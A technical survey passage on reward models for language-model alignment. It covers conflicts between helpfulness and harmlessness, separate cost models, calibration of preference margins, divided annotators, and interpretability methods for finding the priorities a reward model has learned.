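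The 2022 experiments also suggest that limited capacity is not the main problem in a large model. When Bai and colleagues added a third kind of training data, comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on all the data as models trained on each kind separately. Helpfulness and harmlessness, by contrast, conflicted because one set of labels rewards what the other often penalises.

The SmolLM2 results support the same conclusion. The mixed model improved on all eight harmlessness tasks with each increase in size. It preferred the refusal of a dangerous request in 15% of cases at the smallest size, 36% at the next and 69% at the largest. Its accuracy on safe requests with alarming words also rose slightly, from 66% to 68%, so the larger models had not simply come to prefer refusals in general.

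These tests measure whether a model recognises which habit a request calls for. The evidence on scale is less encouraging for a different skill, deciding between two principles that both apply to the same request. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Larger models and more data made flawed responses easier to detect. On tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, the largest model improved steadily with more data, but the smallest did not. On tests of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences, more data brought no lasting gain at any model size.

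One of their results illustrates the training limit. Early in training, the models agreed with 82% of the votes for the longer answer but only 57% of the votes for the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose slowly on the second. The models could evidently learn the exceptions, but only long after the common pattern. They may also be slow to learn rare conflicts between principles. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly found that models memorise too few of the close calls.

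Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary language models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three preference datasets. After adjusting for style, they tested the models on RMB, a benchmark that scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

| Fine-tuning data | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 72B | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 74.3% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 69.4% |
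| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 78.4% | 79.8% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 78.7% | 79.3% | 62.9% | 60.5% |

With ten times the parameters, accuracy on helpfulness rose in every row and accuracy on harmlessness fell, though by almost nothing for UltraFeedback. The pattern was the same when the models had first been trained on the StackExchange votes. Results differed on other safety tests. On RewardBench's safety section, the larger models without the StackExchange training did one to two points better. The table is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that scale alone resolves the conflict between the two objectives, though it doesn't prove that larger models give less weight to harm. The choice of data mattered more than size. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy on harmlessness drops by about ten points between the first row and the last.

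*RMB* (2024) reports that, among the ten best reward models on its benchmark, those that rank high on helpfulness tend to rank low on harmlessness. Part of this trade-off may come from how the ten were selected. A model that is weak on one score reaches the top ten only if it is strong on the other, so a trade-off would appear among the top ten even if the two scores were unrelated across all models.

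Larger reward models seem to depend less on style. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones gave more weight to a response's style than to its overall quality. The base model also mattered, since reward models built on the newer Qwen3 reasoning models did worse than those built on older Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) concludes that interference in chatbots is not confined to small models. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained only for accuracy on mathematics, and its accuracy peaked at 0.59 and later fell by 0.06. When the model was also trained for other objectives, its accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and fell by about 0.15. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because scoring two finished responses is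 a different task from writing one.

### Separate models for separate objectives

If two objectives interfere in one network, developers can train a separate network for each. Meta did this for Llama 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model had a smaller lead, 64.5% to 62.8%.

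The two models' training data partly overlapped. Half of the helpfulness model's data came from Meta's safety labels and public datasets. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's data, and particularly improved its accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. Meta's report doesn't compare the two models with a single one trained on everything, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the separation gained.

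Filtering the training data can more directly give a reward model different priorities from its annotators. Meta left out every safety comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it expected people to prefer the safer response. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but others may have been considered judgements that helpfulness mattered more in that case, and the reward model was not trained on any of them.

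*Safe RLHF* (2023) trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, using separate human judgements of each. The reward model learned from the helpfulness judgements, and the cost model learned to give more harmful responses higher scores. The cost model also learned from labels marking each response as safe or unsafe, which taught it to score safe responses below zero and unsafe ones above. On test data from all three rounds of the project, the reward model ordered 74% of pairs correctly and the cost model 70%.

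Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% of overall preferences. Overall agreement may be lower partly because annotators disagreed about whether helpfulness or safety should come first. Asking about each quality separately keeps that disagreement out of the labels.

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight ν and subtract the result from the reward. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.5, while a refusal has a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −0.5. The answer ranks above the refusal only if ν is below 0.9. The labels for helpfulness and harmlessness don't help in choosing ν, because reward and cost come from different questions and have no common unit.

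Safe RLHF instead trained the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. The weight on cost rises when the chatbot exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. The paper compared this method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate ones inferior to the adaptive method. Ji and colleagues also got better chatbots from separate labels than from a single preference. Both results concern the finished chatbot, and both methods leave the order of principles to the developer, who chooses the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a chatbot can also meet it while giving a few harmful responses, if most of its responses are safe.

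The cost model also has weaknesses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when both responses are harmless, the comparison still trains the model to give one of them a higher cost. This objection isn't decisive, since the model can rank two harmless responses and still keep both below zero. The paper also found heavy penalties for safe responses that contain certain terms, whatever the context, and one response labelled safe received a cost of 0.80. A separate model can therefore have spurious features too.

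A compromise that needs less compute is to give one network a separate scoring head for each objective. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses such a design for a chatbot. Each head learns only from its own objective, but the training signals from all of them still add up in the layers they share. If Tanwar and Atanasova are right about shared neurons, much of the interference would remain even with separate heads.

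Separate scores do make it possible to estimate the annotators' own trade-off, because PKU-SafeRLHF also records an overall preference. Researchers could fit those overall choices to the two margins:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha\,\Delta R - \beta\,\Delta C)$$

Here Δ*R* and Δ*C* are the differences in reward and cost between A and B. The ratio β/α is the weight ν that best matches what annotators did when they had to choose. The dataset also labels types of harm, so researchers could estimate the ratio separately for privacy violations and insults, for example, instead of assuming that one weight fits both.

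## Calibration and the strength of a reward model's preferences

A reward model can favour the same principle as most of its annotators in every type of conflict and still rank the principles differently. Suppose people choose privacy over helpfulness in 70% of conflicts between the two, and honesty over helpfulness in 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those rates correspond to margins of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for the private reply and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for the honest one. A reward model with margins of 3.0 for privacy and 0.5 for honesty also favours both over helpfulness, but it ranks privacy above honesty, the reverse of the annotators' order.

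The mistake matters when honesty and privacy conflict. If the weights of principles can be added together, people's choices imply that they would prefer the honest reply in 79% of such conflicts. But the reward model would score the reply that protects privacy 2.5 points higher.

### Measuring calibration

If a reward model is calibrated, people choose 70% of the responses to which it gives a 70% chance. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the pairs into bins by predicted probability and average the gap between prediction and outcome:

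$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here *n_b* of the *n* pairs fall into bin *b*, conf*_b* is their average predicted probability, and freq*_b* is how often people made the predicted choice. If the probability always referred to the response that people chose, every outcome would count as a success. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by including each pair in both orders.

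Suppose a test set has equal numbers of the two conflicts. The reward model's margins imply that people choose privacy 95% of the time in one and honesty 62% of the time in the other. These figures differ from the actual rates by 25 and 28 percentage points, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 26.5 points.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can get a perfect ECE of zero just by giving every pair the same probability, equal to the average rate. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises such a model, but it is usually above zero even when calibration is perfect. The table compares four possible reward models on the two conflicts.

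| Reward model | Margin for privacy | Margin for honesty | Agreement with people | ECE (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people's margins | 0.85 | 2.20 | 80% | 0 | 0.150 |
| Doubles both margins | 1.69 | 4.39 | 80% | 11.6 | 0.164 |
| Gives both the same margin | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| Reverses the order | 3.00 | 0.50 | 80% | 26.5 | 0.220 |

All four models have the same accuracy. ECE does not show the error in the model with equal margins, and that model gets a better Brier score than the one with doubled margins, even though the latter has the right order. To see the order, researchers have to compare predicted and actual rates separately for each type of conflict.

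Buyl and colleagues' rankings would not separate the four models either, because the rankings depend only on which response scores higher. In every row, privacy and honesty would be preferred to helpfulness whenever they conflict with it. In real data, margins vary within a conflict type, so win rates partly reflect the strength of a preference.

Halving all the scores corrects doubled margins. Rescaling can't correct the reversed model, because multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes their order. The multiplier that best fits people's choices, about 0.38, reduces that model's margins to 1.15 and 0.19, but the model's ECE falls only to 20.6 points and it still ranks privacy first. The correction has to vary by conflict type because the model's errors do.

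### Errors that cancel out

The reversed model predicts an average rate of 79%, close to the true average of 80%. ECE detects the error only because the two conflicts fall into different bins. When they share a bin, opposite errors can cancel. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days in two seasons, and it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in the other. The pooled forecasts look calibrated, but they are too high in the first season and too low in the second.

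Even when calibration errors don't cancel out, rare conflicts between principles barely affect expected calibration error (ECE), just as they barely affect accuracy. An error of 40 percentage points on 2% of the test pairs adds at most 0.8 points to ECE. Measuring calibration separately for each type of conflict would reveal the error, given enough labels.

*InfAlign* (2024) found that calibration can vary between prompts, though it defines calibration differently. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness labels to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, then compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. The mismatch was large for most prompts and varied from prompt to prompt. Other papers use the word even more loosely. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues call a reward model miscalibrated when it disagrees with the human majority, which concerns the direction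 of a preference, not its strength.

### Why strength matters in training

RLHF raises a chatbot's average score over many prompts, so gains in one type of conflict can offset losses in another. Suppose an update makes the chatbot protect privacy in one more conversation but put helpfulness above honesty in five more. If the reward model's margins are 3.0 for the privacy conflict and 0.5 for the honesty conflict, the update gains 3.0 points and loses 2.5, so training would favour it. With people's margins, the total would fall by about 10 points.

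The penalty for moving away from the original chatbot also makes the size of a margin matter. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ the original chatbot, the best possible chatbot under this objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 1 and the original chatbot was equally likely to write either reply in each pair. A chatbot trained with the reward model's margins would write the private reply 95% of the time and the honest reply 62% of the time. With people's margins, it would write them 70% and 90% of the time, the same rates at which people choose them.

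Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different chatbots. A developer can therefore correct a uniform error in scale by adjusting β, but not an error that differs by type of conflict. When β is small, and the penalty therefore weak, which reply scores higher matters more than by how much. At β = 0.1, the chatbot would almost always write the private reply if that scored higher, and would write the honest one 99% of the time if that did. The size of the margin still matters if a third reply gives up some honesty to gain privacy.

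Margins also affect how quickly a chatbot learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the scores vary little among the responses a chatbot is likely to write, even when the reward model ranks them correctly. For two equally likely replies, the variance is a quarter of the squared margin, or 2.25 in the privacy conflict and 0.06 in the honesty conflict. A chatbot trained for a limited time might therefore learn to protect privacy long before it learned to be honest. Developers often normalise scores, but using a single scale for all prompts leaves this imbalance in place. Rescaling the scores separately for each prompt would remove it.

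### How well calibrated reward models are

Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2 by converting the scores of four candidate responses into the probability that each was the best. More accurate reward models tended to be better calibrated. This link was strongest for safety and for answering the question asked, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics because one small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

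Calibration and accuracy also improved together in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which trained a model to give probabilities for different levels of quality. On the original RewardBench, the baseline had an expected calibration error of 26.7% and an accuracy of 70%. The new model reached 10.6% and 81%, and a version with further training reached 5.2% and 91%.

These tests compare a model's confidence with answers that a benchmark treats as correct. They can't show whether a prediction of 70% matches a 70 to 30 split in a population, because checking this requires several people's verdicts on each pair.

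Training on mixed objectives seems to narrow margins. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their combined helpfulness and harmlessness models gave scores closer to zero than the specialised models, even where they still chose the right response. They interpret this as weaker calibration. But the combined models were also less accurate, and a less accurate model should be less confident. To tell whether the margins were too narrow, researchers would have to compare the probabilities they imply with how often people made each choice.

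### Margins when annotators are divided

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, compared margins between pairs where annotators agreed and pairs where they disagreed. They used two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases with only ties and slight preferences.

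One of the reward models learned to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The table gives the average gap between its scores for the two responses in a held-out pair.

| Annotators' verdicts | Average gap between scores |
|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Annotators disagreed | 1.22 |
| Annotators disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

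The last figure is 85% of the gap for pairs on which people agreed. If the gap reflected how evenly people were split, that figure should be close to the one for ties. Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in Bradley-Terry models, even when they trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority verdict. Using all the labels made the models less confident in general. On MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed, the average probability for the response the model favoured fell from 79% to 67%.

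The researchers also checked whether small margins could identify the strongly divided pairs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Reward models with a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, so divided pairs tended to have slightly larger margins than the others. If the other pairs included some that labellers agreed were ties, that would explain part of this result, since those pairs should have small margins too.

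Many of these disagreements had little to do with principles. Among the divided pairs that the researchers read, length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Safety played a part in 16% of the MultiPref pairs and none of the HelpSteer2 pairs. However, one test did involve a conflict of principles. It used MultiPref pairs with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which one response complied with the request, the other refused, and annotators were divided. A language model prompted to act as a judge clearly favoured compliance, choosing the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. The judge was not a reward model trained on the annotators' labels, so the result only suggests how reward models might behave.

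### Corrections after training

A developer can adjust the probabilities without retraining the reward model. *WildReward* (2026), which trained reward models on real users' conversations, did this with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to convert a margin *m* into a probability σ(*am* + *b*). After fitting them on half of a benchmark's data, the researchers measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. But *a* multiplies every margin by the same amount, so it can't change which of two principles has the larger margin. With enough labels, a developer could fit a separate *a* and *b* for each conflict type.

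Correcting for length changes margins unevenly. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat each score as the sum of a response's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of responses of similar length and subtract it. If responses of about 1,500 characters average 2.0 points and those of about 300 characters average 1.2, a long answer loses 0.8 points of its lead over a short refusal. Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The most successful version raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average.

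The method assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If annotators prefer long answers because they are more helpful, the correction removes part of a real preference for helpfulness. In conflicts between long answers and short refusals, this could move the reward model's ranking of principles away from the annotators' ranking as easily as towards it.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) later reports this trade-off. This method and a simple length penalty often raised accuracy on pairs where a length bias misleads the reward model and lowered it on pairs where the bias helps. The paper's own method, which intervenes while the reward model is scoring, raised accuracy on the misleading pairs for length and two other features without harming overall performance. For a bias involving paragraphs, it lowered accuracy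 on those pairs.

Fein and colleagues corrected the score using a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a feature from the model's internal representation. This reduced the correlation between length and score in OpenAssistant's later reward model from 0.61 to 0.07.

A weak correlation between scores and length that remains after correction can still matter in training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) turned the scores of a critic, a model that estimates how well a response will do, into a reward. After a correction, the scores still correlated with length at −0.26 among correct responses and +0.22 among incorrect ones. Training on fully corrected scores made responses 34% longer, while training on uncorrected scores made them 35% shorter. A developer who looked only at the correlation over all responses could miss such opposite correlations. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published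 length corrections on five reward models and found that checks on a fixed set of responses can miss failures that appear once a chatbot trains on the corrected scores.

### How much better, or how sure?

Even a perfectly calibrated margin measures how consistently people choose a response, which can differ from how much they care. Suppose 99% of people prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and 70% prefer a reply that withholds someone's address. The margin is 4.60 for spelling and 0.85 for privacy, but spelling clearly doesn't matter five times as much as privacy.

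A reward model's margin between two responses matches the strength of people's preferences if people share the same values and choose more reliably as the difference between the responses grows. The two differ when people hold firm but opposite views. An even split then gives a margin of zero, the same as for two responses that everyone finds equally good.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to give larger margins to comparisons with stronger preferences, and tests three signs of strength in MultiPref. Using agreement among annotators raised scores on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was clear or slight raised them by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also spent time filling in other answers. The most useful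 sign, agreement, measures how sure people are as a group, so this result doesn't separate strength from agreement.

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure of strength that ignores the scale of the scores. It correlates the sizes of the true differences in value between responses with the sizes of the predicted ones. If we treat people's log-odds as the true differences, the reward model that doubles both margins in the earlier table gets 1 and the one that reverses their order gets −1. Real preference datasets don't record how much people value each response, so researchers can only approximate the measure outside simulations.

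### Reward models that output a distribution

Zhang and colleagues used a form of distributional preference learning to train a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response. The model treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the mean is still zero but the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, 23% strong preferences for each response, and slight preferences for the rest. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a margin of zero.

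This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at identifying divided pairs, and it predicted choices as accurately as ordinary reward models. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting choices. Both improve on single scores, but a developer who relied on them would still misclassify many pairs.

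A second approach uses several reward models, each with its own ranking of principles. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) requires the share of reward models that favour a response to match the share of annotators who do. Three models could match the rates for privacy and honesty. One with a weight of 70% would put both principles above helpfulness, one with 20% would put only honesty above it, and one with 10% would put helpfulness first.

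Other combinations would fit just as well, for example 60% for both principles, 10% for privacy alone and 30% for honesty alone. The rates don't show whether the people who would give up privacy are the same ones who would give up honesty, so the individual models needn't correspond to real groups of annotators.

On four datasets, combinations of two to four reward models matched the annotators' splits better than any single model could if it were treated as predicting that every annotator would choose the response it scored higher. But a single model with calibrated margins can also predict a split such as 70–30, so this comparison doesn't show that several models are better than one well-calibrated score.

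Neither approach measures the uncertainty that comes from training a reward model on too few examples. The models in *RewardUQ* output a score and an estimate of their own uncertainty, which the researchers use to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of a choice. The researchers then penalise ranges that exclude the true rate. For a rare conflict with ten labels, a wide range would be more accurate than a confident estimate of 10%. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead estimate confidence from how close a response's internal representation is to those of labelled examples. They report that using this estimate in training produced better-aligned chatbots.

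RLHF normally needs one number per response, so a developer who has a distribution must still choose which number to use. Halpern and colleagues would instead train a separate chatbot on each reward model. A service could then offer users several answers, match a chatbot to each user's preferences, or pick a chatbot at random according to the reward models' weights. On highly contested questions, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split.

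## Finding priorities inside a reward model

Counting which replies a reward model prefers can show that it ranks helpfulness above privacy more often than its annotators did, but not why. The model may fail to detect that a reply gives out private information. It may detect this but give it little weight. Or it may have learned something else, such as to give apologetic replies low scores. Interpretability research, which tries to describe what a model has learned in terms people can understand, could distinguish these cases. It could also show whether the model's ranking of principles came from the labels or the base model, or arose during training.

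Each existing method does part of this. Some describe only the labels and others only the reward model. Some show that changing a feature changes the score, while others show only that the two are correlated. Most produce a list of features rather than a ranking of principles.

### Features in the preference data

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents a long list of numbers as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a fixed set. Training it to reconstruct the numbers accurately from only a few features at a time tends to produce features that people can name.

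In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues applied this tool to seven preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. For each dataset, an autoencoder learned 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active in a typical pair. OpenAI's GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and described how the two responses differed. A smaller model then used the description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if those judgements correlated with the feature's activity.

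None of this uses the labels, so developers can check the features to see what a dataset could reveal about its annotators before paying anyone to choose between responses. If the responses don't differ in how much private information they give out, the annotators' choices can't show how much they care about privacy.

To find out what annotators preferred, the researchers fitted the labels to one feature at a time, controlling for length:

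$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here *z_j* is the activity of feature *j* in the pair, ℓ is the difference in length, and β*_j* measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen. The table shows some of the results as changes in win rate. LMArena is the current name of Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
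|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

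HH-RLHF's annotators tended to reject replies that complied with illegal requests, while LMArena's visitors tended to reject refusals. A developer who merges the two datasets trains a reward model on contradictory priorities.

To see how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the same labels. They measured each predictor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pair in which people chose A above a random pair in which they chose B. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing (67% by the paper's calculation). The features achieved 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. Together, the two percentages imply that about a fifth of the reward model's signal was missing from the embeddings before the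 autoencoder compressed them.

The missing third could matter a lot for principles. With only 32 features per dataset, a conflict that occurs in 2% of pairs probably won't get its own feature. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features correlate with people's choices but need not have caused them. For example, hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result for sustainability, because three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the pairs that the researchers read, sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

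Some evidence suggests that the features reflect annotators' reasons. In 5,000 pairs for which annotators had explained their choice, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

The changes in win rate are not a ranking of principles. In HH-RLHF, deflecting a question and going along with an illegal request each lower a response's win rate by 14 points, but this doesn't show which reply people choose when one deflects and the other helps with a crime. To find out, researchers would have to select the pairs in which the two features favour different responses, as Buyl and colleagues did with principles.

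One of the experiments does test how labels affect a reward model. A reward model trained on LMArena's original labels picked the safe response in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was most active. A model trained on the altered labels picked the safe response 46.2% of the time and did about as well as the first model on other subjects. The original labels had therefore caused much of the first model's bias towards compliance. This is evidence that reward models learn their annotators' priorities, including ones the developer might not want.

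### Features in the reward model's activations

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of a reward model instead of on embeddings of the data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset. The autoencoder learned 16,384 features from activations three quarters of the way through the network.

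To find the features relevant to safety, the researchers added up each one's activity over all the chosen responses (*h*⁺) and all the rejected ones (*h*⁻) and calculated

$$s = \frac{h^{+} - h^{-}}{h^{+} + h^{-} + C}$$

where *C* is the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature's activity totals 100 in chosen responses and 900 in rejected ones, and *C* is 500, its score is −0.53. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest scores in either direction for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got the top rating.

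Feature 1472 ranked first, with a score of 0.59. GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. By the formula, a positive score means the feature is more active in chosen responses, which would be strange for such content in a safety dataset. The feature may be active in refusals that mention the harmful content being refused, or the paper may be missing a minus sign. Either way, a short description of a feature is not a reliable way to predict its effect on the reward model's score.

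The method uses the annotators' choices and the model's activations, but not the model's scores, so a feature could differ sharply between chosen and rejected responses even if the scoring head didn't use it. To test their features, Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs whose chosen responses stood out most on the safety features, then trained new reward models. Accuracy on safety fell substantially, while accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. Removing the pairs that scored lowest on those features improved safety. The features therefore identify labels that help a model learn about safety, but the experiment doesn't show that the features produce the score.

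Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this gap by building the autoencoder into the reward model. Their model, SARM, cuts off a language model halfway through, passes its activations through the autoencoder, and adds up the active features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Each feature's contribution to the score is its activity *z_i* times its weight *w_i*, so it is clear whether a feature affects the score. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature, scores rose for safe responses to risky prompts and barely changed otherwise. The design did not obviously reduce accuracy. A version with 4.3 billion parameters, which used preference data from Skywork, reached 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a larger ordinary model from Skywork. *SparseRM* (2025) similarly builds a reward model from the autoencoder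 directions that matter most for preference.

SARM's weights alone don't show how it ranks principles, because a feature's effect on the reward also depends on its activity. A feature that GPT-4o described as ethical considerations, including privacy, has a weight of +0.00071, and one described as harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088. If the ethics feature has an activity of 3 and the harm feature an activity of 2, the first adds 0.0021 and the second subtracts 0.0018. The larger version of the model also has about 65,000 features, 192 of them active at a time, so one principle may be spread over many. The descriptions don't fit perfectly either, since one of the three texts given for the ethics feature is only an offer to answer further questions.

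Developers can use SARM to explain its own scores, but not those of a reward model they already use. Zhang and colleagues also didn't estimate the same weights for the annotators' choices, so they can't say where SARM differs from its training labels.

### Detecting a principle and using it

A simpler tool is a probe, like the one that Fein and colleagues used to correct scores for length. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang and colleagues froze a range of reward models and trained probes to recognise harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from the models' internal representations. The probe for one Llama-based reward model distinguished harmful from harmless responses with 91% accuracy. No model ranked near the top on all six qualities, which the researchers take as a sign that reward models struggle to capture several preferences at once.

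High probe accuracy can be misleading. Probes on five quite different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because they gave every response the more common label.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. Suppose a response's hidden representation has two numbers, one for helpfulness and one for privacy, and the scoring head gives them weights of 1 and 0.1. A probe can recover the privacy number perfectly, but raising that number by one unit adds only 0.1 to the score. The problem in such a model is the low weight on privacy, which more examples of private information would not necessarily fix.

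Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models use what a probe detects. They took the average representation of responses with a feature, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to a direction *p* of length 1. They then removed that direction from a response's representation *h* before it reached the scoring head. If *w* is the head's list of weights, the score changes by

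$$\Delta r = -(p \cdot h)(p \cdot w)$$

In the example, removing the privacy direction from a response with a privacy value of 3 lowers its score by 0.3. If the scoring head gave privacy no weight, the score would not change.

In five reward models, removing one direction reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. For uncertainty, each model then favoured direct answers on questions where it had ranked the right answer first and hedged answers where it hadn't, which is better than simply reversing the bias. The method worked poorly for sycophancy and for biases towards the styles of particular language models, which apparently don't lie along a single direction.

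Conflicts between principles may be just as hard to isolate, because which principle should take priority often depends on the request. Tanwar and Atanasova also tested for causal effects by removing and patching neurons, but they tested groups of neurons rather than features with a known meaning.

### Changing a response to see what matters

A contrastive explanation uses altered responses and needs no access to the model's internals. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to alter pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and sensitivity, GPT-4o made the preferred response worse or the other one better. If the model's preference flips, the altered response is a counterfactual. If it stays the same, the response is a semifactual, which suggests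 that the attribute mattered less. The model's sensitivity to an attribute is the share of comparisons that flip when that attribute is altered.

The researchers compared three reward models from OpenAssistant, including the two from the SEAL study. Of those two, only the later one was trained on HH-RLHF. When GPT-4o worsened the preferred responses in the harmlessness half of that dataset, the two models' rankings of the 15 attributes had a correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.60 on the helpfulness data. The method detected a known difference in training, which is a good sign that it measures something real.

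In one of their examples, which resembles the schoolteacher case, a user asks about a phone number. Both models preferred the reply that gave no private information to the one that tried to identify the number's owner, so both results would count as wins for privacy. But the earlier model changed its preference when the better reply became less appropriate, sensitive, relevant, assertive or informative. The later model did so only when the reply became less sensitive or informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the earlier model had not detected the privacy problem and was rewarding the reply's manner and helpfulness.

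The conclusion is plausible, but whether an edit flips a preference also depends on the original margin. An edit that lowers a score by 1 point reverses a preference with a margin of 0.8 but not one with a margin of 1.5. The later model's score also fell when the reply became less helpful, harmless or relevant, but not far enough to change the order. It would be safer to compare the size of the changes, relative to each model's usual range of scores, than to count flips.

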